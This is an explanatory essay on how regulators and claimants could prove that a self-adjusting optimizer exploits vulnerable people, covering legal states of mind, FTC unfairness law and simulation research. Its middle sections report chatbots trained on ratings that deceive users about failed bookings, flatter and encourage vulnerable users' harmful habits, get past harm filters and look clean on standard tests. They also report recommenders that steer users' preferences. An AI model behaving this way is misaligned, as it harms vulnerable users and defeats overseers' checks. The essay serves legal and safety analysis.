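# Proving that an optimizer exploits human vulnerabilities when no one intended it

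## What has to be proved when an optimizer exploits people and no one meant it to?

Social media feeds, advertising systems, shopping sites and chatbots run on software that adjusts itself to raise a number, such as clicks, minutes watched, purchases or thumbs-up ratings. Some ways of raising the number exploit people's weaknesses. Someone who feels low may scroll longer through bleak posts, and a gambler on a losing streak may accept an offer they would ignore on another evening. The software can come to use such methods even though nobody at the company chose them.

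What a regulator or injured customer must prove to hold a company responsible for harm caused by its optimizer depends on the law they use. Some laws contain an effects test, which depends on what a practice does to people, regardless of what its maker wanted. Others also require proof of the company's state of mind, meaning that it intended the harm, knew of it or was careless about it. American law against unfair business practices, the EU's Digital Services Act (its rulebook for online platforms) and the EU AI Act each handle this differently. All three now apply to software whose makers may not know how it gets its results.

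### Training on an objective

An optimizer is a system that its makers adjust, through training or live experiments, to raise a measured score, called its objective. This process produces a policy, a rule that maps the recorded facts about a person, x, to an action, a, which is what the system shows or says to that person. Engineers write the objective but not the policy. In training, the system tries an action, records the score, shifts its internal numbers slightly towards actions that scored well, and repeats this perhaps millions of times. Roughly speaking, the finished policy picks the action with the highest expected score, E[score | x, a]. This formula doesn't distinguish an action that scores well because people enjoy it from one that scores well because they can't resist it.

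*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a video recommender that steers users into a long series. People are reluctant to drop something they have already spent hours on, so the steering raises watch time whether or not they like the series.

A system's makers can miss, for mundane reasons, that it exploits people. Its policy is encoded in many unlabelled numbers. Engineers who repeatedly retrain it and keep the version that earns most may push it towards long-run manipulation without specifying that as a goal. The legal scholar Lauren Willis argues, in work that Carroll and colleagues discuss, that personalised marketing comes in so many versions that a firm may be unable to monitor them all or reconstruct them afterwards. There are signs that this has happened in real systems. Platforms have had to deliberately down-rank angry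 posts and clickbait, which is at least consistent with recommenders having learned to favour them.

### What counts as a vulnerability

Strümke, Slavkovik and Stachl (2023), in *Against Algorithmic Exploitation of Human Vulnerabilities*, call a person vulnerable if lasting or momentary psychological characteristics make it particularly difficult for them to choose autonomously and to act with the consequences fully in view. The definition covers traits, such as an anxiety disorder, and passing states, such as an anxious hour. It also depends on the setting. Their table of examples pairs each state with a context in which it can hurt the person, and four of its rows run roughly like this:

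| State | Context |
|---|---|
| Low impulse control | In-game purchases |
| Excessive fear or worry | A feed of continuous negative news |
| Feeling sad or down | Shopping as compensation |
| Increased risk-taking, as in bipolar disorder | Online gambling |

Exploitation can follow automatically once a user's vulnerable state is linked to the objective the system optimizes. A system that detects an interest in taco recipes and serves more and more of them does no harm. When a depressed user lingers on hopeless posts, the same procedure serves more of those, which may deepen the depression while engagement goes up.

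No single marker identifies vulnerable people, so a model has to infer vulnerability from indirect signs, such as irregular sleep that shows up in the hours when someone is online. Anyone trying to prove the vulnerability later has to do the same. Strümke and colleagues report that passing states are harder to recognise from behavioural data than stable traits, and that models built on proxy signs of illness often perform poorly outside the data they were developed on. A claimant without a diagnosis will therefore have difficulty proving that they were vulnerable.

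### A betting app

In a hypothetical betting app, a model decides which customers get a bonus offer and when. Its engineers trained it only to raise deposits. Its inputs are ordinary account records: the hour, past deposits, and bets won and lost. Early on, it sends offers more or less at random. Suppose an afternoon offer raises a casual customer's deposits by $1 on average, while the same offer at 1 a.m. raises them by $9 for someone who has lost heavily since dinner. Within a few months, most offers go out late at night to people who are chasing losses (betting more to win back what they have lost). No manager asked for this, and the weekly report shows only that deposits are up.

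Chasing losses is a recognised sign of gambling disorder, but many people without the disorder also do it on a bad night. The app's late-night users therefore include some people who are vulnerable long-term and others who are only temporarily so.

Deliberate targeting leaves different evidence. Strümke and colleagues cite a leaked Facebook document, reported by a newspaper in 2017, about identifying users as young as 14 who felt "worthless" or "insecure" and reaching them when they needed a confidence boost. Facebook denied offering tools that target people by emotional state. A case closer to the example is a proposed class action filed in Massachusetts at the end of September 2026. It accuses the betting company DraftKings of using AI to pick out vulnerable gamblers who tend to lose and then enticing them with promotions, according to Law360's *DraftKings Uses AI To Exploit Losing Bettors,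 Suit Alleges*. MobileSyrup's *DraftKings is using AI to target losing bettors with ads* (2026) reports that the company trained a model on its customers' betting records. DraftKings and its rival FanDuel say they have tools to help addicted gamblers slow down, according to CBS News' *Sports betting apps prod and entice fans*. If the allegations are true, somebody at DraftKings decided to look for likely losers, and that decision should have left emails and design documents, which don't exist for the invented app.

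### Five things to show

Leaving legal vocabulary aside, a case against the app's owner may have to establish five things:

1. Some customers were vulnerable when the offers reached them.
2. The policy worked through that vulnerability. A model that simply favoured big depositors might produce much the same mailing list, since people chasing losses deposit a lot, so a bare correlation leaves this open.
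3. The offers changed what people did. Many gamblers who are down $300 at 1 a.m. will deposit again with or without a bonus. Only the difference from the counterfactual counts, meaning what the same people would have done under another system or none.
4. The change harmed them, through lost money, debt or a worsening disorder.
5. A particular firm is responsible. The betting company may have bought the model from a marketing vendor, in which case each can point at the other.

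Few laws require all five in this form. Under an effects test, a regulator may not have to prove the firm's state of mind, and some rules require only that harm be likely. Where the law does require a state of mind, it is proved as part of the link to the firm.

### States of mind and standards of proof

Lawyers rank states of mind by culpability. Purpose ranks highest, and here it would mean that the app's managers wanted to reach people chasing losses. Knowledge comes next, and would mean that the managers had some other aim, such as revenue, but were practically certain that the offers were going to such people. Recklessness means that they were aware of a substantial risk and went ahead without good reason, for example if an analyst had sent them a chart of the 1 a.m. spike and they had set it aside. Negligence requires no awareness, only that a reasonably careful firm would have checked.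 Under strict liability, the firm's state of mind doesn't matter, and the claimant need only show what the app did and that harm followed.

The facts given about the betting app probably establish only negligence. Proving a more serious level of fault would depend on what people inside the firm saw, and a firm that never looks will have seen very little. Many criminal courts treat a drunk offender as reckless even though drink kept the offender from noticing the risk, because they regard getting drunk as the culpable step. A prosecutor could try the same argument against a firm that chose not to check where its offers went. The analogy is loose, though, because everyone knows that drink impairs judgement, and the firm may have had no comparable warning about its model.

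Which state of mind matters, and whose, can change from one claim to the next. In an English case, RTM, a problem gambler, sued Sky Betting and Gaming over its marketing and its use of his data between 2017 and 2019. The High Court held that his addiction made his consent ineffective, but the Court of Appeal overturned that ruling in April 2026. In *RTM v Bonne Terre Ltd*, Lord Justice Warby (2026) said the main question was what someone must prove to establish consent. *Court of Appeal overturns landmark data protection ruling*, by the law firm CMS, explains that the test is objective, so courts consider what the customer did and communicated, not his inner autonomy. According to SCL's *Court of Appeal clarifies consent standard in gambling advertising case*, whether the company knew, or should have known, that he was a problem gambler is also irrelevant to consent. On that one issue, a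 customer of the invented app could prove both the vulnerability and the firm's knowledge of it without strengthening the claim.

Most American law on deceptive trade practices does not require intent, but courts still treat proof of intent as a key piece of evidence, according to Carroll and colleagues, who cite Willis. In financial law, market manipulation must be intentional in the United States but not in the United Kingdom.

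The standard of proof is separate from the ladder and sets how sure the court must be of each fact. In most civil cases in America and Britain, the claimant has to show that the fact is more likely than not. Some American claims, including fraud in many states, need clear and convincing evidence, and a criminal conviction needs proof beyond reasonable doubt. Courts in much of continental Europe require that the evidence convince the judge, even in civil cases.

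Even the lowest of these standards can be hard to meet when a case has several parts. If the five parts above were independent and each were 70% likely, the chance that all of them held would be about 17%. Courts generally consider each part separately rather than multiplying the probabilities, and the parts of the betting app case are plainly not independent. Still, the calculation shows why a defendant has good reason to contest every part.

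### Does manipulation need a manipulator?

Much of the argument about unintended exploitation uses the term "manipulation", and philosophers disagree about whether manipulation requires intent, which the betting app lacks.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum hold that manipulation must be intentional. They define it as covert influence on someone's decisions, typically influence that targets and exploits weak points in how the person decides. They argue that people already expect hidden causes, such as moods, to affect their choices, but don't expect another person to meddle deliberately, and that such meddling robs them of the sense that a decision was their own. On this view the app's unplanned offers are not manipulation, however much harm they do. But the three also call a practice manipulative if a reasonable person should expect it to result in manipulation. That is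 close to a negligence test, and a firm that lets an unsupervised model send bonuses to gamblers might well fail it.

Researchers who test AI models have the same disagreement. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) includes the word "deliberately" in its definition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness, which puts more weight on what the target understands.

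Marcia Baron argues that manipulation requires less than full intent. The manipulator need only aim to get another person to do what they want and be reckless about how, and may be unaware of having that aim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* discusses this view alongside Kate Manne's story of Joan, who gives inattentive relatives extravagant gifts. The gifts make the relatives feel guilty, and it seems fair to call the gifts manipulative, although Joan has no conscious plan to cause guilt. The betting firm meets the first part of Baron's test because it wanted deposits and wrote that into the objective. The second part is whether it was reckless about the means, and the analyst's shelved chart would be important evidence. Without such a warning, the test is much harder to meet, at least if recklessness means disregarding a risk one has noticed.

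The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also discusses a case very like the app, an algorithm that tries out content, notifications and layouts and keeps whatever raises purchases or engagement. One could say that manipulation needs no state of mind, or that the algorithm does not manipulate, but according to the entry many readers will probably dislike both answers. Another option is to blame a designer who took too little care to keep the algorithm away from manipulative methods. Michael Klenk similarly proposes that manipulators are people who disregard whether their way of influencing someone reveals reasons to that person. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, he calls this "indifference" because his earlier word, "carelessness", made manipulators sound lazy. A firm that scores offers by deposits alone looks indifferent in this sense. But so does much ordinary advertising, and Klenk allows that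 manipulation, as he defines it, may often be permissible, so a court would need proof of more than indifference.

Carroll and colleagues describe four axes along which definitions differ, without choosing one definition. The first axis, incentives, is whether influencing people raises the system's score in training. In the betting app, it raises the score by $9 each time, but an incentive alone does not show that a system acts on it.

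Their second axis is the system's intent, not the firm's. A system has intent if its behaviour can be understood as the product of reasoning or planning about its objective. Researchers have proposed formal definitions of intent but have not agreed on how to measure it. However, a definition of exploitation that left intent out would cover even a single harmful offer that the app sent at random while exploring, not just a steady stream of 1 a.m. offers. Carroll and colleagues insist that designers stay responsible either way, so a finding that the model "intended" something would not excuse the firm.

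The app's covertness is ambiguous. The customer sees the offer and knows it is marketing, but probably doesn't know that a model chose the moment because of the evening's losses. Carroll and colleagues think covertness is likely a prerequisite for manipulation, but they admit that it is unclear which facts a person must be unaware of. Others disagree that it is a prerequisite. Moti Gorin describes an employee who, to beat a colleague to a promotion, openly tempts her to drink, knowing she is a recovering alcoholic. If that is manipulation, telling gamblers how the offers work would not solve the problem.

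The last axis is harm. Under one definition that Carroll and colleagues discuss, an action harms a person if she would have been better off on balance had it not happened. Applying this definition requires deciding what would have happened instead. If a gambler would otherwise have opened a rival app at 1 a.m. and lost the same money there, the offer did not harm him under this definition.

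## Can a system learn to exploit vulnerable people by itself?

In simulations, a system can learn by itself to exploit vulnerable people. When researchers rewarded chatbots only for the approval of simulated users, the chatbots learned to pick out the few who approve of bad advice. There is less evidence from real products. It shows that a chatbot can learn to flatter people when its makers didn't want it to, but it doesn't show that the chatbot learned to exploit vulnerable people.

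### When a weakness raises the score

Researchers draw a causal influence diagram to work out what an optimizer stands to gain. One node represents the system's decision, another represents its score, and the rest represent other relevant factors, such as the user's mood. Arrows run from causes to effects. An arrow into the decision marks information the system has when it decides.

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) draw a causal diagram of a recommender that picks posts to get clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions and the opinions affect the clicks, so a path runs posts → opinions → clicks, and the system can raise its score by changing the opinions. For example, an emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict, in which case the system can get more clicks by showing posts that stir up strong emotions. This is called an instrumental control incentive.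 The system has such an incentive over a variable X if, under every optimal policy, its expected score would be different if X took the value that some other decision would have given it while everything else stayed the same. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows this incentive exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through X to the score.

The betting app can profit more simply, from a losing streak that it didn't cause and that began before the offer went out. The streak affects both the betting records that the model reads and how much the customer will deposit. When every optimal policy adjusts its decision to a variable in this way, Everitt and colleagues call it a response incentive. The model doesn't need to observe the variable directly. In their example of a university that predicts applicants' grades, the model never sees an applicant's race, but there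 is still a response incentive on race because the model sees the high school, which depends on race. Deleting a "problem gambler" field from the app's data would likewise do little if the model could still infer problem gambling from the hour and the recent losses.

An investigator could draw such a diagram from design documents before looking at any customers. It would show only that exploitation might be profitable. The criterion depends on which arrows exist, not on how strong they are, so an incentive worth $9 an offer looks the same as one worth a hundredth of a cent. Someone also has to know which arrows belong in the diagram, and a defendant can dispute an arrow that depends on a claim about human psychology.

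Removing the incentive is harder than it looks. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the recommender for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions, so that changing those opinions does not increase the reward. But developers commonly fit such models to past users' clicks. *Discovering Agents* (2022) points out that the predictions then depend on how people react to recommendations, and that the recommender would adapt if those reactions changed. One plausible interpretation is that the recommender is still steering its users.

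### From incentive to behaviour

Carroll and colleagues list ordinary reasons why a system may never act on an incentive, such as too little data, too little training or a model too small to learn the behaviour. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) distinguish three conditions. An incentive is present if some behaviour would raise the score. It is revealed if the learner would pick up that behaviour at above-chance rates, given enough capacity and training. It is pursued if the learner behaves that way. A recommender that learns only from the next click gets no feedback on how its posts affect the user next month, so an incentive to change the user can be present but hidden.

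Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news recommender and changed how it learned. They trained several copies side by side and periodically replaced the worst performers with copies of the best. The objective stayed the same, yet users' interests drifted earlier, faster and further. This is a problem for a court, because a record of the objective wouldn't show the change in training that increased the drift.

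Two later simulations studied the same problem. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), by Micah Carroll, Anca Dragan and colleagues, proposed estimating before launch how a recommender would shift people's preferences, and penalising unwanted shifts in training. The penalised recommenders kept preference shifts much closer to those the researchers had defined as safe. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021), Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a recommender to offer 30 political articles in a row to one of five simulated users. With a left-leaning user, it first learned what the user liked. It then served mostly right-wing articles, which got few clicks but hardened the user's views, and later switched to left-wing articles, which then got more clicks. It did something similar to every user except the centrist.

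Kasirzadeh and Evans say that a system exploits this opportunity if its policy differs somewhere from the one the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations couldn't change preferences. This is a clean counterfactual test, but only a simulator can provide that second world. Both the Krueger and the Kasirzadeh studies also used users programmed to be changeable, so the results show what systems learn to do with such people, but not how common they are.

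### Why 2% of users can be enough

Suppose a chatbot's objective is its average user rating, on a scale from 0 to 1, and 2% of its users are vulnerable. Ordinary users prefer candour. The vulnerable ones prefer flattery, even when it encourages something that hurts them. The ratings here are invented:

| Policy | Ordinary users (98%) | Vulnerable users (2%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candour for all | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.790 |
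| Flattery for all | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.410 |
| Flattery for the vulnerable only | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.802 |

Flattering everyone would sharply lower the average score. The highest-scoring policy flatters only vulnerable users, and its average is 0.02 × (0.9 − 0.3) = 0.012 higher than if the chatbot were candid with everyone. A manager who watches the average sees it rise by about 1.5%, which looks like any other small improvement. But training adjusts the chatbot conversation by conversation. In conversations with vulnerable users, flattery scores 0.6 higher than candour, and no other objective discourages it.

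The chatbot does have to tell vulnerable users from ordinary ones. Flattering a vulnerable user gains 0.6, and flattering an ordinary one by mistake loses 0.4. If p is the chance that a given user is vulnerable, flattery has a positive expected gain when 0.6p > 0.4(1 − p), or p is above 40%. To get from the 2% base rate to 40%, the chatbot needs a cue about 33 times as common among vulnerable users as among the rest. A profile that describes the user as dependent on the chatbot might be a strong enough cue, but one late-night message wouldn't be.

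### Training a chatbot on ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, ran an experiment much like this one. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot model that already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all their tests. Another AI model wrote about 128,000 opening scenarios for it, in four settings:

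- In therapy talk, the user describes a problem such as drinking, gambling or theft and wants to hear that it is fine.
- In booking help, the chatbot tries to book a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, and the booking tool fails where the user can't see it.
- In advice on actions, the user is unsure whether to try something risky for the first time, such as smoking or online bingo.
- In political questions, the user's wording gives away a political opinion.

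In each round of training, the chatbot talked with simulated users, and a language model playing the user rated its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, then trained the chatbot towards the thumbs-up conversations and away from the thumbs-down ones. They repeated this with each new version of the chatbot until the ratings levelled off.

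At first, harmful replies could earn high ratings from all the simulated users. The chatbot began behaving badly within a few rounds, and its behaviour grew more extreme. One therapy user was a pharmacist with a lottery habit who was thinking of taking medicine from work to sell. The chatbot called the plan clever and advised her on keeping the inventory consistent so that nobody would notice. When helping users with bookings, it claimed that failed bookings had gone through or questioned whether the trip was a good idea. When users asked about trying something dangerous, it left out the risks, and many more of them went ahead. It also learned to agree strongly with users' political views, however extreme.

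The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by mixing two groups of simulated users. One group was described as gullible or too reliant on the chatbot, and its ratings rewarded encouragement. The other was described as independent, and its ratings rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were in the vulnerable group, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits while advising everyone else properly. Williams and colleagues saw little sign of the effect weakening as the vulnerable share shrank.

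Harmful behaviour also increased when the researchers trained three of Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters, compared with Llama's 8 billion. They spent less effort tuning those runs and expect the results to understate what the method can do.

### Safeguards that did not hold

Williams and colleagues tried two common safety measures. First, they mixed standard safety examples into every round of training, up to 75% of the data, but this barely reduced the harmful behaviour.

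They also had a second AI model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tested several versions, including one with a written list of principles and one that scored harm on a five-point scale. Filtering often helped, but no version did best in every setting. In booking help, it stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead, even though the filter could see the failed tool calls and its instructions listed hiding errors as an example of deception. In therapy talk, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the chatbot learned harmful habits from the borderline ones that got through.

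Standard tests also missed the problem. The researchers ran two tests of sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and one of toxic language. Even models trained entirely on exploitable users often scored about the same as before. The model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored no differently from the original. Adding safety data improved the scores without making the therapy chatbot much safer, so a company could present misleading scores in good faith.

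General tests miss the behaviour because they seldom contain the cues that trigger it, and without those cues the chatbot acts normally. Williams and colleagues found that an AI judge could recognise overt cases when given the chatbot's replies to the kind of users it was trained on. The judge did worse on subtle steering, and only the company has the conversations needed for this check.

### Harm that the chatbot explains as care

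The researchers also asked a therapy chatbot, trained with users of whom 10% were vulnerable, to write its reasoning in a scratchpad hidden from the user before it replied. In one test, the user was a restaurant owner who had been off methamphetamine for three days and feared losing his job through exhaustion. When his profile described him as overly dependent on it, the chatbot wrote in the scratchpad that the drug would help him keep his job and feel worthy, then urged him to take some. When the researchers changed only his character traits, making him willing to examine what addiction had done to his family, the chatbot helped him plan a week without the drug.

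Almost all the harmful replies came with reasoning of this kind, which appealed to the user's own good, and openly harmful motives were rare. Williams and colleagues compare this to motivated reasoning in people, who can build elaborate justifications for what they already want to do. Their prompt had repeatedly pressed the chatbot for its deepest motives, though, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its answer. An investigator who searched such records for a plan to exploit customers would mostly find stated concern for their welfare. The paired profiles are much better evidence, because the man, his problem and his message stayed the same, and the advice reversed when the traits changed.

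### What the simulation leaves open

The researchers decided in advance that vulnerable users would reward bad advice, so their experiment doesn't measure how often real people do so. Some other details are also artificial. The booking tool always fails, and users who take a harmful step have a good experience and rate the chatbot higher afterwards. Williams and colleagues reply that a small minority of such users would be enough for a model to learn to exploit them, which partly answers the objection. They also cite concurrent work by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, whose study with real people found that training on human ratings can teach a model to mislead its raters on factual and coding questions. That makes the general mechanism more believable, but paid raters are usually anonymous to the model, so it can't learn to single out one of them.

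The models were small and from 2024, and the conversations lasted only one or two turns. The researchers expect stronger training methods to make manipulation more effective. They tried conversations of up to ten turns, but these attempts were too unstable to produce noticeably more harm, so more effective manipulation in long relationships with a chatbot remains a prediction.

The profiles raise a sharper objection. The chatbot read, in nearly so many words, that a user was gullible, and few real users come with such a label. An appendix to the study tests this by changing the cues:

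| What distinguished the two groups | Result |
|---|---|
| Clear hints in the user's message, no profile | The chatbot learned to target faster than before |
| Faint hints in the message, no profile | It struggled after one turn but managed with two |
| Nothing at the start, only later replies | Harmful conversations with 75% of vulnerable users and 20% of others |
| Favourite colour, red or blue | It learned to target faster than before |

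So the chatbot doesn't need the word "gullible", or any concept of vulnerability. It can use any cue that correlates with the ratings. However, half the users in these checks were vulnerable. With that split and the invented ratings above, flattering everybody would score 0.65 and candour 0.55, so a chatbot that couldn't tell its users apart would still score higher by flattering them. If only 2% of users are vulnerable, it needs a far stronger cue before flattering a user raises its expected rating. Favourite colour was such a cue only because the researchers had made it match the groups perfectly. The appendix shows that targeting doesn't depend on an explicit label, but not that a chatbot can target a small minority using faint, real-world cues.

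### Later studies

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied competition. They had two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Twenty simulated people with different biographies chose between pairs of messages, and the researchers trained each model on the winning messages. In one version, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o then checked the messages for problems such as false product claims, disinformation and encouragement of unsafe behaviour.

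Harm increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and problem, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. The largest jump was in Qwen's social media posts. After Qwen was trained on choices and comments, its posts beat the untrained model's about 57.5% of the time, and the share with disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. The exception was Llama's social media posts, which also won more often after training, but the share with disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5%.

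For one part of this, real people compared pairs of product descriptions. They preferred the trained Llama model's in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), close to what the simulation had predicted. Most of that lead must have come from something other than false claims, perhaps livelier writing, because in the main tests the same training raised the share of Llama's pitches with a misrepresentation only from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three extra pitches in a thousand. The deception looks more like a by-product than the source of the sales, and a regulator would have trouble using these numbers to prove that it changed what customers bought.

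The findings also depend partly on the audience. When El and Zou replaced the biographies with bare demographic profiles, false sales claims and populist rhetoric still rose, but election disinformation stayed about the same on average and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. None of the tests included a vulnerable group, so they offer evidence on whether training for approval can produce deception but don't show who it harms.

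Research with real users has begun to describe the people at risk. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) followed 18 American adults who used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support. Many had turned to chatbots because therapy cost too much or friends seemed tired of listening. They valued the help but also described dependency and one-sided validation, and some kept using the chatbots despite knowing the risks. The study had no comparison group using a chatbot with a different objective, so it can't separate the effect of training from that of loneliness or a lack of care.

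Vecchione and colleagues cite a finding that comes closer to the mechanism. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher reported in 2026 that training models to be warm makes them substantially more sycophantic, and that the effect grows when users disclose a vulnerability. The developers reward only a friendly manner, yet vulnerable users get worse treatment than others. Apparently, a system can learn to treat vulnerable users differently without being rewarded for it.

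### The GPT-4o update

The best-documented case in a real product is OpenAI's April 25, 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. Users complained that it had become absurdly flattering. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* adds that it endorsed harmful things. OpenAI restored the earlier version, which took about a day according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy*.

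In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback. Its fuller account, *Expanding on sycophancy*, explained that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including one that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

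The checks before launch failed to catch the model's sycophancy. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that some testers found the model slightly "off", but they had no explicit instructions to look for sycophancy. Good results in A/B tests, which compare versions on randomly chosen users, persuaded the company to go ahead. Those tests counted thumbs-up ratings among their measures, and a model that has learned to win approval by flattery will do well on that measure.

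This is strong evidence of unintended learning. OpenAI doesn't appear to have wanted a sycophantic product, and it withdrew the product within days and blamed its own training. But its account is an early assessment of several changes made at once, and it doesn't isolate how much the ratings contributed.

The case is much weaker evidence of exploitation. A general shift towards flattery would produce the same complaints as flattery aimed at vulnerable people. To show targeting, someone would have to compare the model's replies to vulnerable users with its replies to other users, before and after the update. OpenAI acknowledged that people had started to use ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice", so some of the people it flattered were probably vulnerable. Even equal flattery could hurt them more than others, which might be enough to count as exploitation under an effects test.

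Williams and colleagues write that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do something gravely harmful happened on some of the only platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. One was run by Chai Research, which had published a method of training chatbots for engagement. The chatbot replies in press screenshots resembled those in the experiments. The researchers say only that engagement training could have produced these replies, and the resemblance doesn't rule out other causes, such as a model copying bad advice from the internet.

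## What must the Federal Trade Commission prove in an unfairness case?

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer protection agency in the United States, can stop an unfair business practice without proving that anybody meant harm. It must prove that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits don't outweigh it. The test is based on effects, so in principle it covers an optimizer that learned on its own to exploit people. But the FTC's clearest wins involve companies that took money without permission, while the betting app's customers approved every deposit.

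### The wording of section 5(n)

Section 5 of the FTC Act makes "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce unlawful. Congress added subsection (n) in 1994 to limit what the FTC may call unfair. The text, in govinfo's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 45*, has four elements:

1. The practice causes injury to consumers or is likely to.
2. The injury is substantial.
3. Consumers cannot reasonably avoid it themselves.
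4. Benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh it.

Established public policy, such as an existing statute, can count as evidence of unfairness but can't be the primary basis for the finding. The subsection doesn't mention the company's purpose, knowledge or carelessness. It also doesn't mention vulnerability, which matters mainly because it can explain why some customers couldn't avoid the injury.

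The FTC can sue in federal court, or hold its own hearing and order the company to stop. A company that challenges such an order goes to a court of appeals, which must accept the agency's findings of fact if evidence supports them. This helps the agency when a case depends on disputed statistics. Civil penalties are harder to get, because they require proof of knowledge. Individuals can't sue under section 5, but most states have similar statutes, and many of those allow individuals to sue.

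### The fight over children's advertising

Congress banned unfair practices towards consumers in 1938 without defining them. In a 1964 rule on cigarette labels, the FTC named three considerations: whether a practice offends public policy, whether it is immoral or unscrupulous, and whether it substantially injures consumers. The Supreme Court quoted them with apparent approval in 1972. According to J. Howard Beales, who ran the FTC's consumer protection bureau in the early 2000s, the agency then claimed that any one of them was enough to make a practice unfair.

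In 1978 the FTC proposed rules, known as KidVid, that would have banned all television advertising aimed at children under eight, banned advertisements to older children for sugary foods that cause tooth decay, and required disclosures for other sugary foods. The FTC justified the rules partly on the grounds that children are especially vulnerable, so KidVid was an early attempt to use unfairness law against persuasion that works through a weakness. The agency nearly lost its power as a result. The *Washington Post* called it the "National Nanny", and Congress let the agency's funding lapse for several days and didn't formally reauthorise it for fourteen years.

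Beales blames the backlash on commissioners who wrote their own values into law. Luke Herrine, in *Unfairness, Reconstructed* (2025), attributes it to a newly united business lobby, and points out that Congress had encouraged the rules and that they were generally popular. Both men accept the test that came out of the episode, but they still disagree about how boldly the agency should use it.

### Susceptible buyers and emotional harm

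In a policy statement that all five commissioners supported, the FTC (1980) made unjustified consumer injury the main basis for finding a practice unfair and stopped relying on immorality. Congress later wrote most of this into section 5(n).

The statement explains that the FTC steps in when a seller "unreasonably creates or takes advantage of an obstacle" to free choice. Its role isn't to second-guess purchases. The words "takes advantage of" cover obstacles the seller did nothing to cause, such as a losing streak or a gambling disorder. One of the statement's examples is undue influence over "highly susceptible classes of purchasers", such as promoting fraudulent cures to seriously ill cancer patients.

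A footnote narrows this considerably. The cancer case, *Travel King* (1975), mainly involved deception. The patients' susceptibility was one reason the FTC banned the advertisements instead of requiring fuller disclosure. Because undue influence is hard to define, the agency said it would act only against "substantial coercive-like practices and significant consumer injury". A bonus offer on a phone, even one made at 1 a.m., isn't obviously coercive.

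According to the statement, emotional harm "will not ordinarily make a practice unfair". Another footnote says that emotional effects might count in an extreme case with clear tangible injury, and cites the federal ban on harassing late-night calls by debt collectors as a comparison. A complaint that a feed makes sad people sadder would therefore probably fail unless the FTC could also show illness, self-harm or lost money.

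Health and safety risks do count. The statement cites a 1973 case against Philip Morris for distributing free razor blades in a way that let small children get them. The company presumably didn't want children to have the blades, which posed no special danger to most adults who received them. The case resembles that of an optimizer whose output is harmless to most people but dangerous to a few. However, Philip Morris settled, so no court tested the theory.

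### The cheque-printing website

The closest precedent for an optimizer is *FTC v. Neovi, Inc.* (2010), a decision by the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, about a website called Qchex that let people create cheques online from 2000 to 2006. A user registered with a name and an email address, then entered bank account details. Qchex produced a valid cheque that needed no signature and emailed or posted it to the payee. For most of that time, Qchex did not effectively verify that the account belonged to the user. Bank details are fairly easy to find, so fraudsters used the site to draw on other people's accounts.

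Over six years Qchex froze more than 13,750 accounts for fraud. Their users had drawn nearly 155,000 cheques worth over $402 million, more than half the total value drawn through the site. Victims included Goldman Sachs and the FTC. In one case, a man who had won a woman's trust online arranged for her to receive a $4,000 cheque as a gift. He suggested she keep $1,000 and wire the rest to a friend who he said had lost his luggage in Nigeria. She wired the money, and the cheque turned out to be worthless.

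Qchex did try some safeguards. Its staff had a tool for spotting suspicious patterns but made little use of it. In 2005 the company began paying a few cents into each new user's bank account and asking the user to report the amount. This test didn't apply to emailed cheques, and someone who passed it for one account could then draw on others.

Qchex argued that its users created the cheques, because the software did nothing without their input. The judges replied that by that logic a publisher doesn't create books, since authors supply the words. They held that one violation can have several perpetrators and that the FTC Act doesn't require actual knowledge of the harm. A firm is liable if its practices contribute to someone else's ill-intentioned scheme and the injury is a predictable consequence.

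The court also accepted an estimate as proof of substantial injury. Nobody could say exactly how many cheques were fraudulent, so it relied on the share of the cheques' total value that came from frozen accounts. Some victims probably never noticed the withdrawals, and those who did spent time and money getting reimbursed, so they couldn't reasonably avoid the injury. On benefits, the FTC's expert testified that large banks offered the same service more cheaply and securely, and Qchex answered with one executive's unsupported declaration. The judges upheld the ruling for the FTC, which had been made without a trial. Qchex had to hand over $535,358, its total revenue, and couldn't restart the business without verifying accounts.

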